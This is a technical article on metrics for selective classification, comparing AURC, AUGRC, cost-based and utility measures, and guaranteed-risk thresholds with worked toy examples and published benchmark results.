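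The trapezoid rule, starting from a risk of 0 at zero coverage, gives the same values as the formula. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses this rule, gives tied cases the average weight of their block, and notes that the plain average can change a comparison. Suppose one model's only error among ten predictions is at rank 2, and another model errs at ranks 7, 8, 9 and 10. The plain averages are 0.09 and 0.10, but the trapezoid areas are 0.085 and 0.08. With 10,000 cases and a 20 percent error rate, the plain average and the trapezoid area would differ by only 0.00001.

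The formula shows that the AUGRC always improves when accuracy or the failure AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. If the ordering is perfect, only the second term remains, and if the score is useless, the AUGRC equals half the error rate. The AUGRC also responds correctly to the change that made the failure AUROC misleading in the previous section. If model A got its tenth-ranked prediction wrong as well, its plain-average AUGRC would worsen from 0.08 to 0.09.

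### How the two areas can disagree

An error at rank $r$ adds $1/n$ to the generalized risk at every coverage from $r/n$ upwards. There are $n-r+1$ such coverages, so the error's weight in the AUGRC is $(n-r+1)/n^2$. (An appendix to the paper gives $n-r-1$, which would make the last rank's weight negative.) With ten predictions, the weights fall in equal steps from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10, whereas the AURC weights fall mostly over the first few ranks.

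Four more toy models show what follows from this. The AUGRC values are plain averages over the ten coverages.

| Model | Ranks of errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| D | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.194 | 0.13 |
| E | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| F | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

C has a better AUGRC than D but a much worse AURC. From 10 to 30 percent coverage, C has made one error and D has made none. From 50 to 90 percent, C has made one and D has made two. They tie at 40 and 100 percent. An extra error adds the same amount to the AUGRC at any coverage, so C's advantage at five coverages outweighs D's at three.

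The AURC compares error rates instead. One extra error raises the error rate by 100 percentage points when the model has answered one case, 50 when it has answered two and 33 when it has answered three. These add up to 183 points in D's favour. C's advantages from 50 to 90 percent coverage add up to only 75 points, because each extra error there is one among five to nine answers.

C and E have the same accuracy, failure AUROC and AUGRC, but E's AURC is half of C's. F has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than C, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues use a similar example with 20 predictions as evidence that the AURC is broken. But at 30 percent coverage, F makes no errors, while a third of C's answers are wrong. F is therefore the right choice for someone who plans to answer only the most confident 30 percent of cases, though C is better for answering at least half.

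Traub and colleagues maintain that selective risk is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds, which seems too strong because the AUGRC averages it too. Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so doubling the AUGRC gives an average of selective risk weighted in proportion to coverage. Coverages above one half get 75 percent of the weight, compared with 50 percent in the AURC, and coverages below one tenth get 1 percent, compared with 10 percent. The choice between the two areas is therefore partly a guess about which coverages people will use.

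### What changed in the benchmark

To see whether the choice matters in practice, Traub and colleagues used an existing benchmark with 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. These include camera-trap photos of wild animals, tissue slides, house numbers and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of the scores are computed from the same network's outputs, while others require training the network differently or running it many times with randomness, which also changes its predictions.

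For each dataset, they drew 500 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the test set and drawn from it at random with replacement. They averaged each area over several training runs, ranked the 13 scores within each sample and averaged the ranks. The top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the six datasets.

The paper also reports ranks on the original test sets, which differ less under the two areas. The same score came first, or tied for first, under both areas on all six datasets. The top three changed on CIFAR-10, the house numbers and BREEDS (photographs sorted into broad categories), but stayed the same on the other three datasets.

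Some of these changes are also very small. On the house numbers, eight of the 13 scores had an AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00344. (Traub and colleagues multiply their values by 1,000, so their tables list these as 3.38 and 3.44. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which reports the AUGRC for language models alongside the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, leaves out this factor.)

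On BREEDS, part of the difference between the AURC and AUGRC rankings came from tuning. Each ranking used the training settings that did best by its own metric on separate validation data. The entropy of a network trained with an option to abstain ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When both rankings used the settings with the best validation AUGRC, this score tied for first by AURC, and both rankings had the same three scores at the top. Selecting settings by AURC had therefore led to a worse test AURC than selecting them by AUGRC. This is only one case, but we would expect it if a few confident errors make the AURC a noisy guide for tuning.

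Traub and colleagues also tested whether the rankings were stable by comparing every pair of scores across the 500 bootstrap samples with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Most differences were significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers choose how many bootstrap samples to draw, and with 500 of them a difference well below its own standard error can be significant. The two areas order these scores differently on these test sets, but the order could change with new images.

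The clearest example is CIFAR-10, where four confident errors gave the more accurate method the worse AURC, as described earlier. Among all 13 scores, that method's abstention score ranked eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC, while the entropy score that had ranked above it fell from fifth to seventh. Their AUGRCs, averaged over five training runs, were 0.0044 and 0.0047. On a test set of 10,000 images, one error adds at most 0.0001 to the AUGRC, so the four errors together account for less than a tenth of 0.0044.

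Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, which is a strong practical argument for the AUGRC. But wrong labels still affect the AUGRC. An error at rank 1 has about twice the average weight in it, compared with almost ten times the average in the AURC with 10,000 cases.

### Do confident errors deserve the extra weight?

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* considered the AUGRC but chose E-AURC. The paper evaluates Android malware detectors that can refer uncertain cases to human analysts. It argues that confident errors deserve more weight because they remain accepted as the threshold rises and the detector rejects less confident predictions. Analysts get no chance to catch these errors because the detector never refers them.

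This is a good reason to give confident errors more weight than others, but the AUGRC already does. Among ten predictions, an error at rank 1 is present at all ten coverages and an error at rank 10 at only one, so the AUGRC weights them 10 to 1. The AURC weights them 29 to 1 because it divides by the number of answers, which makes an error count for more when the model has given few answers.

Justifying that requires the malware study's other reason, its focus on low coverage. If a company automatically acts on only the most confident 5 percent of predictions, it needs to know what fraction of those are wrong. An error rate of one in ten would be alarming, even though it adds only 0.005 to the generalized risk. The AUGRC is a poor guide here because it gives so little weight to low coverages.

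In the malware study's data, E-AURC and AUGRC ranked the 16 combinations of detector and confidence score in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The study also notes that two detectors, DRMD and DeepDrebin, were 0.87 points apart in E-AURC but only 0.26 points apart in AUGRC, with both areas multiplied by 100. These gaps are hard to compare because the AUGRC of a useless score is only half its AURC, so gaps in AUGRC tend to be smaller. E-AURC also subtracts the area of a perfect ordering, which AUGRC does not.

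### One measure or two?

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) study systems that rank possible diseases from a patient's symptoms. They compare two confidence scores, the top suggestion's own score and its margin over the runner-up, to see which better indicates whether that suggestion is right. Both scores describe the same suggestions, so accuracy is identical.

When accuracy is fixed, AUGRC depends only on the failure AUROC. The two measures therefore rank the confidence scores in the same order, and reporting both adds no independent evidence. Jiang and colleagues found that the AUGRC formula matched the measured areas in their own results to within 0.00001.

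On very rare diseases, one of their systems had an AUGRC of 0.317 with the margin and 0.343 with the top score. Its accuracy was about 25 percent, so the AUGRC would be 0.278 with a perfect ordering and 0.373 with a random one. The formula converts the two measured areas into failure AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.66, which are easier to interpret. The 95 percent interval for the difference in AUGRC (margin minus top score) ran from −0.037 to −0.017, so the margin was clearly better.

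This redundancy affects any comparison of confidence scores for one fixed classifier. In Traub and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the top-class probability and the entropy came from the same network with the same settings, so AUGRC and failure AUROC rank them identically. The AUGRC adds information when accuracy differs, as it does between a single network and an average over many random runs. It then combines accuracy and failure AUROC by a fixed formula, while failure AUROC alone ignores the difference in accuracy.

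Models C and E show that the AURC is not redundant in this way. Neither is the accuracy at a single low coverage. In another of Jiang and colleagues' tests, a word-matching program linked disease names in medical texts to a standard vocabulary. The margin had a better AUGRC than the top score (0.102 against 0.113), but its most confident 10 percent of links were less accurate by 8.2 percentage points. The interval for that gap included zero, so the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, someone who planned to accept only the most confident 10 percent of links would choose the wrong measure by following the AUGRC.

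### Which area suits which use

The AUGRC is the better default for benchmarking methods that will mostly run at high coverage, as in a hospital that sends only its hardest scans to a specialist. The main concern there is how many wrong answers get through per incoming case. The AUGRC is also safer when the test labels contain mistakes or the model's most confident errors are too few to measure reliably.

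The AURC makes more sense when users will accept only a small share of predictions and care about the error rate among those they accept. It needs a large test set with carefully checked labels because it puts most of its extra weight on the few cases that are hardest to estimate.

The failure AUROC ranks confidence scores for a single classifier in the same order as the AUGRC, but on a more familiar scale. Adding the AURC would show whether the remaining errors are concentrated among the most confident predictions. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the AUGRC to the range of possible coverages if that range is known. Model A, which already had the better average selective accuracy at coverages of 0.8 and above, also has the lower average generalized risk there, at 0.167 against B's 0.2.

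## When costs should decide instead of the area

The AURC and the AUGRC average over coverages because a benchmark's author doesn't know which coverage a user will want. A user who knows what a withheld case costs can do without the average. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a withheld case costs $g$, the expected cost per case at any threshold is

$$\text{cost} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{coverage} + g \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

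The user can work this out at every threshold and take the model and threshold with the lowest cost.

### Where models A and B change places

Suppose models A and B sort cases into ten classes. The most probable class then always has a probability of at least 0.1, so withholding can pay at any $g$ up to 0.9. Each model at its best threshold gives:

| Rejection cost $g$ | A answers | A's cost | B answers | B's cost |
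|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.06 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.16 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.24 |

For any $g$ below 1, B's cost is lowest when it answers only its first seven cases, which gives a cost of $0.3g$. The best number of cases for A to answer grows as the cost of withholding rises, and once $g$ passes 0.5, A should answer everything, at a cost of 0.2. The two costs are equal when $0.3g = 0.2$, so B has the lower cost when $g$ is below 2/3 and A has the lower cost above that.

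B has the better AURC and AUGRC. A plot of each model's lowest cost against $g$ shows the switch, which no single area could show because one number per model gives only one ranking. With real data, the thresholds should be chosen on one labelled sample and the costs measured on another, since using the same sample for both makes any model's cost look lower than it is.

The cost $g$ often depends on who handles the withheld cases. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues studied networks that classify ovarian tumours in ultrasound images and refer uncertain patients to doctors, who also make mistakes. They added the doctors' errors to the network's and divided by the total number of patients. This is the cost formula with $g$ equal to the doctors' error rate on the referred patients. That rate isn't constant, because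 the doctors also erred more often on cases where the network was uncertain.

Selective risk leaves out withheld cases, so using it alone would favor answering almost nothing. The joint error rate is lowest at some intermediate coverage. For patients from hospitals seen in training, a temperature-scaled network did best when it answered 95 percent of cases, while an ensemble trained by another method did best at 60 percent. The temperature-scaled network gave the best joint system despite a mediocre AURC (0.077, against a best of 0.067). However, the test set had only 278 patients, and the seven methods' summary scores over coverages from 0.5 to 1 ranged from 0.388 to 0.394, so their order may well be due to chance.

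### Averaging over unknown rejection costs

When we don't yet know $g$, we can average over rejection costs instead of coverages. Estienne and colleagues do this with the ECUAS$_n$ family of metrics (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems).

The analysis starts from Chow's rule, under which the user accepts an answer if $u \le g$, where $u$ is the answer's expected cost computed from the model's probabilities. With the 0/1 loss, $u$ is one minus the confidence.

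The model then receives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $g$ for a withheld one. If its probabilities are true, answering only when confidence is above $1 - g$ gives the lowest possible expected loss. The model therefore can't lower its expected loss by reporting false probabilities, which makes this loss a proper scoring rule. With a single value of $g$ the measure is coarse, because it treats all confidences above $1 - g$ alike.

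Estienne and colleagues therefore integrate the charge over $g$, from 0 up to the largest useful value $u_{\max} = 1 - 1/K$ for $K$ classes, with weights proportional to $g^{n-1}$. A weighted average of proper scoring rules is also proper. For $n > 0$ and a 0/1 loss $\ell$, the charge for one case is

$$\frac{\alpha_n}{n+1}\,u^{n+1} + \frac{\alpha_n}{n}\,\big(u_{\max}^n - u^n\big)\,\ell, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{n+1}{u_{\max}^{\,n+1}}.$$

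The first term covers rejection costs below $u$, where the user rejects the answer and incurs a cost of $g$. The second term covers rejection costs above $u$, where the user accepts the answer and incurs a cost if it is wrong. For $n = 0$, the second term becomes $\alpha_0 \ln(u_{\max}/u)\,\ell$. ECUAS$_n$ is the average cost over the test set, so lower is better.

When $n = 1$ and there are so many classes that $u_{\max}$ is practically 1, ECUAS$_1$ works out as the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence. The penalty for an answer with confidence 0.8 is then $0.2^2 = 0.04$ if it is right and $0.04 + 2 \times 0.8 = 1.64$ if it is wrong. If such answers are right 80 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.36. Claiming a confidence of 0.95 for the same answers would raise it to 0.38.

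The parameter $n$ determines which rejection costs matter. With $n = 1$ they all have equal weight. With $n = 0$, costs between 0.001 and 0.01 weigh as much as costs between 0.01 and 0.1, so the metric emphasises users for whom an error is far worse than a withheld case. A large $n$ puts nearly all the weight on costs near the maximum, where the user accepts almost everything, and the metric approaches the error rate. The charge for a wrong answer shows the difference:

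| Confidence in the wrong answer | $n=0$ | $n=1$ | $n=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.62 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.00 | 1.01 |

Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ for high-stakes uses. With this setting, though, the metric is even more sensitive than the AURC to a few confident errors. A single wrong answer or wrong label at a confidence of exactly 1 makes the metric infinite unless the program first caps the confidence below 1.

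### What the ECUAS experiments found

The experiments compare classifiers for text, images and speech before and after recalibration. Estienne and colleagues normalise the metric so that 1 is the value for a system that ignores its input and always reports the class frequencies. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, two networks came out in different orders:

| Network | AURC | ECUAS$_0$ | ECUAS$_1$ |
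|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.0092 | 0.237 | 0.141 |
| VGG19 | 0.0075 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| VGG19, recalibrated | 0.0081 | 0.180 | 0.117 |

VGG19 is about 100 times larger than ResNet20 and more accurate, but overconfident. It ranks above ResNet20 on AURC and ECUAS$_1$ but below it on ECUAS$_0$. Recalibration cut VGG19's ECUAS$_0$ by 42 percent and made its AURC slightly worse. On news articles, an uncalibrated GPT-2 classifier had an ECUAS$_0$ of 1.004, so a user who relied on its probabilities as given would do no better than with class frequencies.

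The same decision theory determines which probability a language model's confidence score should estimate. A model might answer "Paris" or "It is Paris", and both are right. The user's rule depends on the probability that the meaning is right, so the score should add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. Earlier experiments found that scores based on meanings work better, and Estienne and colleagues use this argument to explain why.

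One test of four language models used 455 trivia questions, with the answers judged by hand because automatic marking was often wrong and changed the ranking of systems. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stated confidence and the probability of the generated text had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025), but their ECUAS$_0$ was 0.462 and 0.272. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of the two was better depended on $n$. The stated confidence was much worse than the text probability with $n = 0$ (0.503 against 0.213) and slightly better with $n = 1$ (0.113 against 0.121). Each of those figures depends on fewer than 30 wrong answers.

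In these results, the stated confidence of a small Mistral model with an error rate $e$ of 23.1 percent has an AURC of 0.673. That can't be an ordinary average of running error rates, which would be only $e(1 - \ln e) = 0.57$ even if every error ranked first. The most likely cause is the handling of ties, which are very common in stated confidences.

### Does the confidence have to be a probability?

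Estienne and colleagues object that the AURC ignores calibration, but whether that matters depends on how the user sets the threshold.

Suppose model B reports a confidence of about 0.99 for its seven right answers and about 0.95 for its three wrong ones, while A reports about 0.8 for everything, with tiny differences that preserve the order of its answers. With ten classes, ECUAS$_1$ is 0.40 for A and 0.63 for B, which reverses the AURC's ranking. If a user with a rejection cost of 0.1 trusts these confidences and accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9, B answers all ten cases at an average cost of 0.3, and A answers none at an average cost of 0.1. A user with labelled data would see that B's errors all have a confidence below 0.97 and set the threshold there. B's average cost would then be 0.03, compared with 0.06 for A at its own best threshold.

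The second user needs only the ranking. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their metrics may not suit someone who sets the threshold empirically and doesn't need interpretable scores. The objection still holds for users without labels, but it is weak for a hospital that can label a few thousand of its own cases and could also use those labels to recalibrate the model. ECUAS$_n$ is also a single number for each $n$, so, like the AURC, it can't show where one model overtakes another.

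### When some errors cost more than others

So far we have treated every error as equally costly. A measure that depends only on the ranks of the errors can't reflect unequal costs. Lei and colleagues prove this with two systems that give the same answers but swap the ranks of two wrong ones. Both systems have the same accuracy, AURC and E-AURC, even if those two errors have different costs.

Suppose Model A's two errors are on an algebra exercise, with a cost of 1, and a drug dose, with a cost of 15. In the first version, the algebra error is at rank 5 and the dose error at rank 9. In the second, they are swapped. The AURC is 0.106 either way, but at 80 percent coverage the model's only error is the algebra answer in the first version and the drug dose in the second.

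Lei and colleagues measure this with a utility of 1 for a right answer, minus the error's cost for a wrong one, and minus 2 for refusing a question that has an answer. At 80 percent coverage the average utility is 0.2 for the first version and −1.2 for the second. At full coverage both have −0.8. If the two errors are at ranks $r < s$ and cost $L_a < L_b$, the area under the utility curve differs by

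$$\frac{s-r}{n^2}\,(L_b - L_a),$$

which is 0.56 here.

The measures can also rank systems in opposite orders. If one system gets only the dose at rank 9 wrong and another gets only the algebra at rank 5 wrong, the AURC ranks the first higher and the utility area ranks the second higher. The two questions also need different confidence thresholds. If the penalty for refusing is $C$, the best rule is to answer when the probability of being right is at least $(L - C)/(1 + L)$. With $C = 2$, a system should always attempt the algebra but give the dose only when its probability of being right is at least 0.81.

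The theorem applies to the AURC with the 0/1 loss. Someone who knows the costs of errors can use them as the loss, and selective risk then distinguishes the two versions of model A. Lei and colleagues reply that this still leaves out the value of right answers. In their example, one answer is 10 percent likely to be right and has an error cost of 0.1, while another is 90 percent likely to be right and has an error cost of 1. The expected error costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so the cost-weighted area would favor ranking the answer that is probably wrong first.

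Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse because they lack the necessary information or rest on a false premise. Language models judged the cost of errors by picking the most and least harmful of four possible mistakes, over and over. The resulting scale runs from 0.07 to 105, with a median fixed at 2. On 1,500 of the questions, its rank correlation with the judgments of 25 people was 0.71. Some of the results for 20 models were:

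| Model | Normalised utility area | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got the most answerable questions right but ranked fourteenth. This ranking is weaker evidence about unequal costs than one might infer from the theorem. Models are rewarded for refusing half of the questions, and the main comparison records only whether each model answered or refused, so much of the difference between models probably comes from how readily they refuse. Ranking the models again with all costs set equal would separate the effect of unequal costs from that of readiness to refuse.

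The penalty for refusing also changes the ranking of the models. The ranking is fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4, starts to change noticeably at 8 and changes a great deal from 16. Gemini 3.5 Flash is near the top when refusing carries no penalty and falls as the penalty grows, while GPT-5.6 Sol rises. Models A and B swap places for the same reason.

### Fixing an operating point

Many users can't put a number on these costs at all. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a driving system that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. Such users can still set a minimum coverage or a maximum error rate, as in Pietraszek's two alternatives to a rejection cost, and compare models at that point:

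| Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of at least 0.7: best selective accuracy | 87.5% | 100% |
| Full coverage: accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Error rate of at most 10%: highest coverage | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Error rate of at most 15%: highest coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error rate of at most 20%: highest coverage | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A practical procedure needs three sets of labelled cases:

1. Choose the model and confidence score on the first set, by selective accuracy at the required coverage or by coverage at the permitted error rate.
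2. Set the threshold on the second set.
3. Apply the threshold unchanged to the third set, and report the coverage, the selective accuracy and the counts behind them.

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, also argue that whole-curve areas don't suit a system with a preset threshold. They propose a score for one threshold that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones in proportion to their confidence. This score depends on the size of the confidence values, so calibration matters again. Coverage and selective accuracy at the threshold need only the numbers of total, answered and correctly answered cases.

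### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold may meet the permitted error rate on a labelled sample by luck. Model B makes no errors in its first seven answers, but a model with a true error rate of 35 percent would also get seven answers right in a row about 5 percent of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore use an upper bound on the true error rate to choose the threshold. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), takes a permitted error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of failure.

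If the model accepts $m$ cases and gets $k$ of them wrong, the bound is the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

SGR sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tests the middle case's confidence as a threshold. If the bound is below $r^*$, it tries a lower threshold to accept more cases, and otherwise it tries a higher one. Each test halves the remaining range, so $n$ labelled cases require about $\log_2 n$ tests. Each test uses $\delta$ divided by the number of tests, which keeps the total chance of failure at most $\delta$.

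The guarantee can require a lot of labelled data. With 5,000 labelled cases and $\delta = 0.001$, SGR runs 13 tests, and certifying an error rate of 1 percent requires at least 943 accepted cases with no errors.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and it fails when that distribution changes. It also requires labelled cases that were not used to train the model or choose the confidence score. The loss has to be 0/1 because the bound is calculated from a count of errors. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a poor one will lead to low coverage. It limits the average error rate over all accepted cases, so the rate for one class or one group of patients can be much higher.

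The proof also has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search picks later thresholds based on earlier results. Testing a short list of thresholds fixed beforehand, with $\delta$ divided by the length of the list, avoids this problem.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three image datasets with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, with a permitted error rate of 1 percent, the classifier answered 78.6 percent of new images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. In all 38 combinations of network, task and permitted rate, the error rate on new images stayed below the reported bound.

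But the reported bounds are tighter than the formula allows. In the CIFAR-10 example, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of 5,000 labelled images with 31 errors, and the paper reports a bound of 0.99 percent. If the true error rate were 0.99 percent, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12 percent of the time, but 99.9 percent confidence requires that chance to be at most 0.1 percent. With $\delta = 0.001$ shared among 13 tests, the formula gives a bound of roughly 1.5 percent. In the experiments, the thresholds carried over well to new images from the same source, but the claimed 99.9 percent confidence doesn't apply to the reported bounds.

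### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* applies the whole procedure to chemistry. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses as a spectrum, and a network ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match this spectrum. The paper counts an answer as right if the true molecule is among the top $K$ candidates. An ensemble of five transformer networks ranked the true molecule first for 17.4 percent of the test spectra and in the top 20 for 57.0 percent.

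The paper used a validation set to choose the confidence score with the lowest normalized AURC. For exact matches, that was the probability of the top candidate. For the top 20, it was the entropy of the candidate probabilities, averaged over the five networks. SGR then set the threshold on half of the 17,556 test spectra, with $\delta = 0.001$, and the other half gave these results:

| Permitted error rate | Exact match: coverage | Exact match: error rate | Top 20: coverage | Top 20: error rate |
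|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | 99.97% | 42.8% |

A laboratory that needs exact identifications with at most 20 percent errors could use about one spectrum in twenty. If a chemist can check a list of 20 candidates, the laboratory could use 42.5 percent of spectra at the same error limit. The 99.97 percent in the last row requires no skill in ranking, because the error rate is already 43 percent when no predictions are withheld. A simpler ensemble, whose top 20 candidates did not include the correct answer for 52 percent of spectra, reached up to 87 percent coverage at the last row's limit.

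The guarantee is more conservative when the model accepts few cases. At the 20 percent limit for exact matches, SGR accepted about 450 spectra, and their error rate was 7 percentage points below the limit. For the top 20, it accepted over 3,700, and their error rate was less than 3 points below.

Two of the conditions are more favourable than a working laboratory's. The true molecule is always among the candidates, which a laboratory searching for an unknown compound can't ensure. Also, the 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, about six each. Spectra of the same molecule probably tend to succeed or fail together, but the binomial bound assumes they are independent, so the guarantee is likely too optimistic for molecules the laboratory has not measured before. Drawing one spectrum per molecule for the labelled sample would bring it closer to independence but leave far fewer cases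 for setting the threshold.

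## Comparing classifiers by their curves

Model B has the larger area under its accuracy-coverage curve, but model A is the better choice at full coverage. To compare two classifiers, we have to decide which part of the curves matters and whether the difference would survive a new test set. This procedure covers both:

1. Tune each model's confidence score on separate data. Then run all the models on the same test cases and mark their answers by the same rule.
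2. Check whether one curve dominates. If so, the choice doesn't depend on coverage.
3. If the curves cross, note where.
4. Average the selective accuracy over the usable coverages only.
5. Resample the test cases in pairs to get an interval for the difference.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

Neither A nor B is more accurate at every coverage, but A has the higher average accuracy if only coverages of 80 percent and above are usable. It is best to choose the usable range before drawing the curves, because someone who has seen where they cross can pick a range that favours either model.

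### Resampling cases in pairs

A paired bootstrap draws $n$ cases at random, with replacement, from a test set of $n$ cases. For each case drawn, we keep both models' answers and confidence scores. We then recompute both curves and record the difference in area. We repeat the whole procedure many times, for example 2,000, and the middle 95 percent of the differences gives an interval. More repetitions make the interval steadier but no narrower, so this method avoids the problem with the significance tests in the AUGRC benchmark.

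Both models need the same draws because they tend to get the same cases wrong. Suppose one model gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and another gets 180 wrong, with 150 of those errors in common. Their accuracies differ by 2 percentage points. Treating the two error counts as independent gives this difference a standard error of 1.75 points, so it could easily be chance. With pairing, only the 80 cases that exactly one model gets wrong add noise. The standard error falls to 0.89 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

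Pairing doesn't make a very small test set adequate for comparing classifiers. Suppose A and B rank the same ten cases in the same order. A alone is wrong on case 5, B alone is wrong on cases 8 and 10, and both are wrong on case 9. A resample leaves out case 5 with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. When it does, B is wrong on every case that A gets wrong, so B can't have the larger area. This happens often enough that the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero.

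If cases come in groups, we should resample whole groups. For the mass spectra in the previous section, that means resampling molecules and keeping all the spectra of each one. The interval applies only to the models as trained, and retraining them from a different random start could move the difference outside it.

Some comparisons replace the area with each model's coverage at a permitted error rate. This number can be very unstable. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) measured it at a 5 percent error rate. One model, Kev-9B, could answer 12 percent of decisions when its threshold came from those same decisions, but only 2 percent when the threshold came from other data.

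### Correcting for many comparisons

The 13 confidence scores in that benchmark form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would still produce about four significant differences.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of $0.05/m$, $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied it to six tests on 12 open language models, using 2,000 resamples of questions that all the models shared. The fifth smallest p-value was 0.008, below its limit of 0.025, and the sixth was 0.968, above its limit of 0.05.

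After a correction for multiple comparisons, an average difference can remain clear even when no individual difference is. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared the coverage a language model reached in many languages at a 5 percent error rate. On one dataset, English reached 80 percent, 14 points above the average language (interval 6 to 24). After the paper widened the intervals to hold for all the languages at once, it could not show that any particular language was below English.

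### Classifiers that change places

Nadeem and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of this kind, using five classifiers: linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, support vector machines with linear and radial kernels, and a random forest. Most of the data came from simulations of gene-expression measurements, with 20 useful features and 380 irrelevant ones. They trained each classifier on 50, 100 or 200 samples and tested it on 10,000 new ones. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the curves.

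Some pairs of curves crossed, some started together and diverged as the classifiers rejected more cases, and others stayed about the same distance apart. At least one pair crossed in 43 of the 90 experiments, and at least one pair diverged in 64. In the simulation where the random forest overtook the radial support vector machine, the curves for linear discriminant analysis and the linear support vector machine also crossed. These two classifiers were almost equally accurate with nothing rejected. The linear support vector machine led at rejection rates from about 3 to 45 percent, and discriminant analysis led above that.

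The simulated crossings are reliable because they rest on 10,000 test samples and 100 repetitions, but crossings may be less common in practice. They occurred in 40 of the 72 experiments whose settings the researchers chose freely, and in only 3 of the 16 completed experiments whose settings the researchers estimated from real tumour data.

Curves also crossed on real tissue samples, but the evidence is weak. The colon cancer data came from only 62 people, so at 50 percent rejection one person changes accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. Nadeem and colleagues gave no intervals for the differences.

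### 523 image classifiers

In 2023, Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, using the top-class probability as the confidence score. They gave an example of two models whose curves cross. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches). But EfficientNet's selective accuracy did not exceed 95 percent at any coverage, while the transformer's did at every coverage below 50 percent. Of the two, someone who needed more than 95 percent accuracy would have had to choose the model with the worse AURC.

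Galil and colleagues therefore also ranked the classifiers by their coverage at 99 percent selective accuracy. Only vision transformers got beyond 30 percent coverage, and the best reached 47 percent. Transformers trained in other ways did much worse, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. The researchers could not identify what the successful training methods had in common.

Its evidence on distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, is stronger because the researchers compared pairs of models with the same architecture and training apart from distillation. Distillation almost always raised the failure AUROC, and by more than the other training methods they tested.

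Cattelan and Silva's later fix for EfficientNet's confidence score changes how we should read its crossing with the transformer. The coverages at a 2 percent error rate were:

| Network | Confidence score | Coverage at 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Top-class probability | none |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Largest output after rescaling | 55.3% |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | Top-class probability | 36.2% |
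| ViT-L/16-384 | Top-class probability | 61.9% |

With the new score, EfficientNet is ahead of the smaller transformer at this error rate as well. The comparison is not quite even, because the transformers still use their original scores and might also improve with tuning. But the example shows why tuning belongs at the start of the procedure. Tuning also needs little labelled data, since Cattelan and Silva got nearly the full benefit on ImageNet with fewer than 500 labelled images.

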